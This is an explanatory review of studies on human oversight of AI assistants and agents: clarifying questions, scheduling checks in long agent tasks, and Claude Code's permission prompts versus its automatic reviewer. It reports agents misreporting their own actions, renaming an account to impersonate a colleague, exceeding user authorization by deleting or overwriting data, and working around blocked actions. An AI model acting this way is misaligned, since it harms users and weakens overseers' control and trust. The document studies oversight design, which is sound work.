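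If a participant chose to do the fitting, both answers recommended it. The correct answer said the job could be finished within five days, while the faulty one said the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The faulty answer followed the participant's preference and gave the delivery time accurately, but it broke the one-week deadline, as anyone who compared it with the list of requirements could see. Some other breaches took a little arithmetic to spot. In one, the neighbour's access started on the 12th and lasted seven days, so it ended before the last visit on the 22nd.

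The researchers assembled all the answers from paragraphs prepared in advance, so both groups saw answers of about 200 words with the same 18 breaches. The main difference was that users who were asked clarifying questions got the options they had chosen, while the assistant picked options at random for the other group.

The researchers planted breaches of requirements rather than factual errors because more participants noticed breaches in a pilot with 21 people. Six spotted a breach, but only one spotted a factual error. Spotting a factual error required comparing the answer with its sources.

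After reading each answer, participants either accepted it or picked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. The instructions told them to judge the answer against the requirements and their own preferences, but did not mention errors.

### Less checking, more acceptance

People who had answered questions checked less, accepted more and were happier with the assistant. All the differences in this table are statistically significant.

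| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Average time judging it and writing any request | 81 s | 60 s |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
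| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

A few very slow readers probably widened the gap in reading time. In a statistical model that gives such readers less weight, the reduction was 23%, compared with 32% for the simple averages. People also read correct answers faster after clarifying questions (53 seconds versus 76), so they weren't just spending less time puzzling over errors. These figures exclude the time spent answering the questions, so users may not have saved any time overall.

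The questions raised acceptance by about the same amount for correct and faulty answers, so they hardly changed how well people's decisions separated the two. The gap in acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Treating each decision to accept or reject as a two-level score gives an AUROC of 0.61 without questions and 0.62 with them.

Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty, and users behave as they did in the experiment. Clarifying questions would lead them to accept 135 more correct answers and 13 more faulty ones. This does more good than harm unless accepting a faulty answer is more than about ten times as bad as asking for changes to a correct one. In the experiment, where two-thirds of the answers were faulty, the questions led people to accept 26 more faulty answers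 for every 15 more correct ones.

The figures for whole answers exaggerate how many extra errors people missed, though. People asked for options that suited them better in 19% of cases when the assistant had picked at random without asking questions, and in 11% when it had asked. Such a request counted as rejecting the answer, even if the person had not noticed the breach.

The written requests help separate these reasons. People named the breach in 38% of faulty answers when the assistant asked no questions and in 30% when it did. They asked only for something else in 23% and 18%, respectively. So about 8 of the 13 extra points of acceptance came from people naming fewer breaches, and that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The evidence that questions made people check less is stronger than the evidence that they made people miss more errors overall.

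### Breaches in the parts the assistant had asked about

The results are clearer when the breaches are divided by whether the assistant had asked about the part of the decision where they occurred. For example, the late bracket was a breach in a part the assistant had asked about if it had asked who would fit the lock, and a breach elsewhere if it had asked only about the lock and the neighbour's access.

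| Faulty answers only | No questions | Questions, breach elsewhere | Questions, breach in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the breach in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later said they had noticed the breach | 50% | 43% | 37% |

In the first three rows, the last two columns differ significantly. Each breach appeared equally often in both columns, so the difference isn't due to the assistant happening to ask about the parts where breaches were hardest to see.

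When the breach was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered questions named it about as often as people who had answered none, even though they had read the assistant's answer faster. Faster reading alone therefore doesn't explain the missed breaches. Reading time was also about the same wherever the breach was, so people don't seem to have slowed down when they met one in a part they hadn't been asked about.

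Participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the breach. They kept it in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, and in 92% of those where they said they had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have inflated these reports, because participants gave them after the researchers had explained each breach.

### Two explanations

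Zheng and colleagues explain the results partly by *conversational grounding*, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough to continue. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described it in 1991. One person asks a question, the other answers, and the first shows that they have understood the answer. Both can then treat the matter as settled.

The exchange about the lock follows this pattern. The assistant asks who will fit it, the user chooses to fit it themselves, and the plan includes "do it yourself". The user has good evidence that the assistant understood the choice. The exchange never covered the delivery date, but the user can easily conclude that everything about the installation is settled, including that date.

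Several of the ratings fit this explanation. After answering questions, people felt better understood, saw less need to double-check, and reported fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of. Yet their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that people thought the particular task needed less work, not that the assistant was more reliable in general.

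Another possible explanation is that people liked the answers better. The paragraphs about parts the assistant had asked about followed the participant's own choice, while the other paragraphs followed an option picked at random. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves may have skimmed a paragraph that offered that option, or decided that it was worth putting up with a late bracket.

The figures on noticing give this second possibility some support. When the breach was in a part the assistant had asked about, 37% of people said they had noticed it, but only 23% named it. When it was elsewhere, 43% said they had noticed it and 37% named it. People may therefore have been more willing to overlook a breach they knew about if the paragraph gave them what they had chosen. But the difference in noticing was not significant, and the figures for noticing rely on what people remembered.

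The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who answered a question also got a response fitted to their reply. A test could include a group who chose their preferences on a form before the conversation, so that they got equally well-fitted responses without any exchange with the assistant. If they accepted as many breaches as the people who had answered questions, personal fit would be the better explanation.

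Zheng and colleagues suggest that personal fit explains much of why people kept more of the faulty paragraphs in the parts they had been consulted on, and that grounding explains the general drop in checking. The grounding explanation is less certain, since two well-fitted paragraphs out of three could also make people feel that the whole answer needed less checking.

Familiarity may partly explain the faster reading, since people who had just weighed fitting the lock themselves against paying someone already knew what the paragraph would be about. It doesn't readily explain why they would accept a two-week wait, though, unless they were reading mainly to see whether the answer matched their choice.

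### Feeling understood and getting a correct answer

The questions made people more satisfied, even though both groups received the same number of breaches. The answers did suit their preferences better, which is a real benefit. But people named fewer of the breaches in the parts the assistant had asked about, and a designer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed this.

An earlier study of voice search, described in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), also found that clarifying questions improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yidan Yin and colleagues in which AI responses made people feel heard, but less so when the responses were labeled as coming from AI. How well understood people feel can therefore depend on how an answer is presented as well as what it contains.

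Google's researchers reported a similar preference for questions in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. In interviews, people valued questions about their health problem even if these delayed the answer by several turns. The researchers then had 130 people discuss a health concern of their own with both the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model and a version trained to ask for context, in random order. People rated the version that asked for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. Unlike the standard model's screen, its screen also showed the best answer so far in a separate column, so the questions may not account for the whole difference. The ratings don't measure whether people came away with correct information or checked it.

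Studies disagree about whether questions increase trust. Zheng and colleagues cite *Ask Before or After?* (2026), by Gyuyeon Jung and colleagues, as evidence that clarifying questions can increase users' trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of three ratings of trust. Yet 81% of the people who had answered questions agreed that doing so had made them trust the final answer more. Those people had not used the version without questions, so they could only guess how much they would have trusted it.

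The questions didn't add much effort, either. Only 17% of the users who were asked them agreed that answering was an effort, and both groups found the assistant's answers about equally demanding to judge. But each question came with two options to choose from. An open question, where the user has to think of and type an answer, would probably take more effort.

Expressing doubt seems to have the opposite effect on checking. In Kim and colleagues' medical quiz, the phrase "I'm not sure, but" made people accept fewer wrong answers. A clarifying question also implies that the assistant doesn't know something, but the doubt appears to be resolved once the user replies.

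### How far the results apply elsewhere

Participants didn't bear the consequences of an unmet requirement, such as a late lock or a deposit of two months' rent. They earned £3 for a session that typically lasted 17 minutes, with a promised bonus of £0.20 for careful answers. They also hadn't set the requirements themselves. People may be quicker to notice a missed deadline when it is their own than when they have just read about it, and they would have more reason to check.

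Other features of the experiment probably made breaches easier to catch than they would be in practice. The answers were short, the requirements stayed beside them, and the instructions told people to judge the answers using the requirements. Most participants (143 of 180) said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. Even so, people who had answered no questions named only 38% of the breaches. Users who have to remember their requirements while reading a much longer answer might well catch fewer.

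The questions were also better than many that real assistants ask. GPT-5 wrote three candidates for each part of a decision, and two researchers rated them and kept the best. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10 on average. Poor questions lowered satisfaction in web search, and they might make users more suspicious of the answer instead of less.

Finally, the researchers fixed the number of breaches, so the questions could not prevent any. Outside the experiment, asking for missing details can prevent errors. *Towards Better Health Conversations* describes earlier research in which language models identified medical conditions accurately from complete written cases. When lay people acted out the same cases in conversation with the models, performance fell by more than half, largely because the people left out important details.

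People kept 57% of the faulty paragraphs without questions and 66% with them, though this difference was not significant. If the same rates applied elsewhere, an assistant that asked questions would need to make about 14% fewer errors than one that didn't, just to leave users with no more uncaught errors. Asking for a missing fact could easily prevent that many, but asking about taste, such as whether the user prefers a quiet hotel or a central one, might make the answer suit the user better without preventing any errors.

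### Keeping users alert after a question

Zheng and colleagues suggest several remedies but have not yet tested them. An assistant has a record of which parts of its answer it asked about, so it could check those parts again for breaches before showing them to the user. With the smart lock, this would mean comparing a two-week delivery with a one-week deadline, and the assistant has both figures. The check would take none of the user's time.

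The assistant could also show which requirements it had checked and which parts of its answer relied on assumptions. The wording would matter, because marking installation as "covered" could strengthen users' impression that it needs no further attention.

After answering, the assistant could also ask a question that sends the user back to a particular requirement. For example, it could point out that the bracket takes two weeks and ask whether that meets the deadline. A general "Does this plan look right?" would probably help less, since the user could approve it without comparing anything.

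## Scheduling checks in long agent tasks

In a long task, one early mistake by an agent can waste all the work that follows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. A user who checked soon after the message could have saved most of the run, but a user who has to check after every step gains little from using an agent.

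Even a fairly reliable agent is likely to make an error in a long task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes 10 steps without an error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 30 steps only about 21% of the time.

### How errors build up

Multiplying the success rates of subtasks can underestimate how often an agent completes a long task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks that involved calling web services. The models' pass rate on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the subtasks. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so an agent can sometimes pass without completing every subtask.

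The failure rate may also change during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that it is roughly constant, so that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a similar task twice as long. Ord has since concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time at each step of hard tasks and 2% at each step of easy ones, and half of its tasks are hard. It fails 11% of the time at the first step, but only 4% of the time at the eleventh if it made no errors in the first ten, because few of the tasks that get that far are hard. Either way, a designer who can't tell hard tasks from easy ones can space the checks further apart once a user has confirmed the early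 steps.

Evidence from failed runs also supports checking early. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the task failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on that information. These figures leave out errors that agents corrected in successful runs, so they probably exaggerate how rarely agents recover.

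### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The five tasks included filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing *Overcooked*, a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

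Most runs followed the same pattern. Participants first *confirmed*, comparing the final screenshot with what they had expected. If something looked wrong, they *diagnosed* it by going through the agent's steps from the beginning. They then *corrected* the agent by explaining the mistake, and waited while it *redid* the work from the faulty step. Of 40 runs, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In two of the invoice runs, participants preferred to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves.

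The agents' own reports could be misleading. In one hotel search, the agent's activity list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Participants also failed to identify an error in five of the 40 runs. In three of those, all in the cooking game, they saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

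### Where to put the checks

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the time a task is expected to take. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The terms mean the following:

- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step *j*.
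- *P* is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, found by multiplying their success rates.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end of the task, with the best choice of later checks.
- *F*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. The sum covers every step since the last check.
- *D*(*m*) is the time the user spends inspecting the steps one by one until they reach the error.
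- *K* is the time the user needs to explain the correction.
- *R*(*m*) is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step to the end, because the agent may fail again.

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule. *K* doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, since the user has to explain every error no matter when they find it.

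Each value of *V* depends on later ones, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. With only step 5 left, the user spends one unit confirming it. The step fails 15% of the time, and inspecting and redoing it then takes two more units, after which the user has to confirm it again. If *x* is the expected total time, then *x* = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *x*), which gives about 1.5 units.

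With steps 4 and 5 left, a check after each would take 3.1 units, while a single check after both would take 2.4. The best schedule therefore skips the check after step 4. Continuing back to the start, and leaving out *K*, gives these results:

| Steps left | Best place for the next check | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 5 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
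| 2 to 5 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 to 5 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after the two unreliable steps and again at the end. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the agent redoes step 2 and the user checks next after step 3. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

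When all the steps are alike, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Let *p* be the success rate of a step, *s* the time to inspect it and *t* the time to redo it. With a check every *n* steps, confirmation takes *c*/*n* per step. An error is on average about halfway between two checks, so inspecting and redoing add about (1 − *p*)(*s* + *t*)*n*/2 per step. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which happens when

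*n* = √(2*c* / ((1 − *p*)(*s* + *t*))).

In their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues used an agent success rate of 91% and assumed that a user takes 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo it. With these values, it is best to check about every four steps. Checking every three or five steps would add only about 3% to the time spent on checks and repairs, so a designer doesn't need very precise estimates. If the agent's success rate rises to 99%, the best interval grows to about 12 steps. Better agents need fewer checks per step, but a user who gives them longer tasks may still face several checks.

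### The test with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent with planted errors, copied from mistakes real agents had made. In the cooking task, for example, the agent went to the tomatoes instead of the onions. Each person did an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step cooking task, once with a single check at the end and once with the model's schedule. Each person also had one run without an error, so that they would not always expect one.

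Scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for cooking and 7% for image editing. It varied even more with where the error occurred. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the user had already spent time confirming correct work and there was little left to redo.

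The 13.54% probably overstates the average saving, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only make those runs longer. But some real runs contain several errors, which would make checking more valuable.

The agent's execution also took up most of the measured time, at 78%, compared with 13% for confirming and 9% for diagnosing. Seven runs of about four minutes each would take nearly half an hour, yet sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so participants probably didn't sit through all the waiting included in the totals. If users do something else while an agent works, its delays matter less to them and interruptions matter more, but the scheduling formula has no term for interrupting other work. Many participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*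 (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a set of three small studies at Microsoft, wanted to leave an agent running and come back later.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference. Most said the checks had not disrupted the task. Participants' comments suggest why some people would rather wait until the end. One wanted frequent checks for an elaborate task like planning a trip, but only a final check for groceries. Another compared the agent to a new employee, who should show intermediate work until they have earned some trust.

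These preferences can conflict with the agent's reliability. Many participants considered shopping trivial, but it had the lowest success rate per step, so the model scheduled checks there more often than they expected. The model also counts only time. A wrong grocery item and a payment to the wrong account may take equally long to redo, but a designer would want a check before the payment regardless of the formula.

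The test had no condition in which people checked every step, but the researchers simulated other schedules 5,000 times each. In these simulations, too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than one with the best number of checks placed at random, so for tasks with similar steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

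### Taking part in planning and approving each step

A larger experiment did include approval of every step, though it measured accuracy rather than time. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an agent based on GPT-3.5, now an old model, that first wrote a plan and then carried it out. One group took no part in either stage. A second could edit the plan, a third approved or changed each action, and a fourth did both. Every participant did the same six simulated tasks. The agent's original plan was flawed in the first three and correct in the last three.

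| Share of tasks carried out correctly | No involvement | Edited plan | Approved actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

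The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. User involvement helped when it let people fix a particular fault. The currency plan put two trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so one trade never happened unless the user split the step. People who could only approve actions couldn't add the missing one. In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and users who were asked to approve each action could reject it.

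Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct, and significantly reduced accuracy on the alarm task. A designer who invites users to revise every plan therefore needs to consider the mistakes users may add as well as those they may remove.

Taking part also didn't help people judge when to trust the agent. After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct result. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust in the plans was well placed 50% or 51% of the time in all four groups. Half of the original plans were flawed, so people would have scored about the same by trusting every plan. Trust in the execution was well placed 64% to 66% of the time, again with no significant difference between groups. The researchers suggest that the plans looked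 convincing because they were well organised and covered most of the request.

Participants who edited plans or approved actions were less confident in the stage they had worked on, and taking part in both stages was more mentally demanding. But lower confidence did not make their trust more accurate.

### Whether users recognise an error when they see it

The scheduling formula assumes that a user who checks a wrong result always notices the error. If the user misses it and confirms the step, the check is wasted. The model also treats everything before that step as correct, so the next diagnosis starts after the real mistake and can't find it.

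Users miss many errors even when their only job is to look for them. In the last of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished web searches. They compared a plain record of the agent's steps with a new display that listed the requirements, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They caught errors faster with the new display (230 seconds instead of 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The new display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if that was wrong, and the green check marks may have reassured people.

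An earlier study in the set shows that a wrong answer can look reasonable. Twelve participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none worked out the right answer.

Programmers also miss errors in finished work that appears to run correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the basic tests. They fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. They had nearly always done some checking beyond those tests, but often just reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero, but testing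 a cancelled charge would not. A scheduled check is therefore likely to work better if it asks the user to check a specific requirement than if it asks whether everything looks right.

The same experiment suggests that a good time for a check is just after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may be much smaller. If it holds, an agent that has just had to redo a step should ask for the next check soon, while the user is still alert. Zhou and colleagues' schedule can also make the next check earlier after an error, but only because the agent has gone back to an unreliable step, not because the user is more alert.

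Developers sometimes avoid having to schedule checks by giving agents smaller jobs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 developers, some delegated small tasks so they could review only the result instead of watching the agent. The end of each task then serves as a checkpoint, and the developer decides when it comes.

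## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what happens when an assistant asks too often

Under Zhou and colleagues' schedule, the user checks an agent's work every few steps. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked much more often. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the agent requested approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). The prompts depended on the type of action, not on a confidence score, so Claude Code asked about commands that were almost certainly right as well as doubtful ones. Anyone who started a long job had to stay nearby to approve each step.

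In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or their employers had chosen another setting. From late October it extended the default to most of its other apps. Anthropic argued mainly that permission prompts gave little protection because people approved nearly all of them.

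### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

The approval rate may be high because nearly all the requests are harmless. Figures from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, support this. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking, and needs approval only for actions outside it. OpenAI introduced its own automatic reviewer for these requests in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, of which 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved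 713 of them. If those decisions were right, a careful person would also have approved 99% of the requests, so a 97% approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

The other explanation is that people have stopped reading the prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about their use of agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were no more careful about approvals than the others.

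The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 3% of the harmless ones because they prefer a different command. They would approve 96.9% of all requests if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they caught none.

Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. That may be true, but a plan also contains many choices a user might want to change, so people would probably reject more plans even if they read both with equal care. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, rates plans and side-by-side file changes as the most informative things to show a user, and a raw one-line command as one of the least.

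The 39% doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, so it also doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. In He and colleagues' experiment, people were no better at deciding which of an agent's plans to trust than if they had trusted every plan.

### How people avoided the prompts

Many users responded to constant prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex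 run any command beginning with "python".

These settings matter because a rule such as "always ask" protects only the people who leave it on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make clear what would happen to their files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but what it does depends on the contents of the script. The reports don't show how common such damage is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

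### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what they were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the research company recorded what the tester chose. Anthropic then ran its automatic check on the same commands.

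The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If most people had been reading the prompts and approving them because they were harmless, they should have rejected most of these commands. The result favours the second explanation, at least for the testers. It also suggests that adding an ordinary prompt to the automatic check would help very little, since requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

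Callers to the RoomLine booking service did far better, correcting 90% of wrong values when the system explicitly asked them to confirm. But their job was easier because they knew what they had just said. About one in five of the values they had to confirm was wrong, so they also had good reason to listen. A programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears, and then has to work out what that command would do.

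The testers' rejection rate also fell over a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate did not change with session length. The fall in the testers' rate fits approval fatigue, although those who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. If the testers had kept rejecting 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed 874. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or seen no reason to protect a test environment. Asking less often in each session would not directly address any of these causes.

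A low catch rate also means that users spend more time answering prompts for each error they prevent. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds (both figures are invented). With a catch rate of 13.6%, users would spend about ten hours answering 7,350 prompts for every dangerous command they stopped. At 5%, they would spend about 28 hours. Even 28 hours is worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a temporary file.

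### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The company says teams using auto mode submit about 25% more completed code changes. It also chose the dangerous commands for the test, and an automatic check may do better on clearly dangerous commands than on doubtful ones.

The test environment probably made the testers look worse than people working on their own projects. Approving a command that deletes files is less careless when the files have no value to anyone. Testers therefore had a reason to take less care that didn't apply to the automatic check. The researchers recorded only what testers approved, so some testers may have noticed the danger and decided that it didn't matter. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

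Even so, these objections would have to explain a very large gap. If real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still well below the check's 89%. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the check stops a larger share of clearly dangerous commands than people clicking through ordinary prompts do. The researchers didn't ask any group to read every command carefully, so the experiment doesn't show that the check is better than a careful reviewer.

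A check's value also depends on how many harmless commands it blocks, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. If that rate still held in August, the check's AUROC on these yes-or-no decisions would be about 0.94. If the testers rejected harmless commands as often as ordinary users do, about 3% of the time, the testers' AUROC would be about 0.55, barely better than chance. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different groups.

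Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

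These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as the others, for example, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both groups. Users at that time had also chosen auto mode themselves, and may have used it for different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence to it.

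### What the automatic check decides

Anthropic designed auto mode so that most actions would not need the second model. In the March version, the agent could read and search files without a review. It could also edit files inside the project, because programmers can usually undo these edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. The second model reviewed all other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

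The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision designed to err towards blocking, and it would have blocked 8.5% of the employees' ordinary actions. In the second, the model reasons at more length about the flagged actions, which reduced the figure to 0.4%. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's justifications for them.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. A wrong block therefore often wastes only the agent's time, whereas every unnecessary permission prompt interrupts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer handled 720 requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. It denied seven, and the agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask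 the user in the other three.

The check's weakness is judging whether the user has given permission. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the researchers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the shared record of those changes. Only the user can settle whether the request covers that, so a more accurate estimate of the danger wouldn't help.

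Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured the behavior of testers who hadn't been told to be careful.

### What experienced users do instead

Users who turn off the prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when permission prompts were still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

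The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The figures fit that account but don't show how well the newer habit works. Someone who has used Claude Code 750 times in a few months may have worked differently from the start, and may attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. About 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late if the agent has already deleted something the user can't recover.

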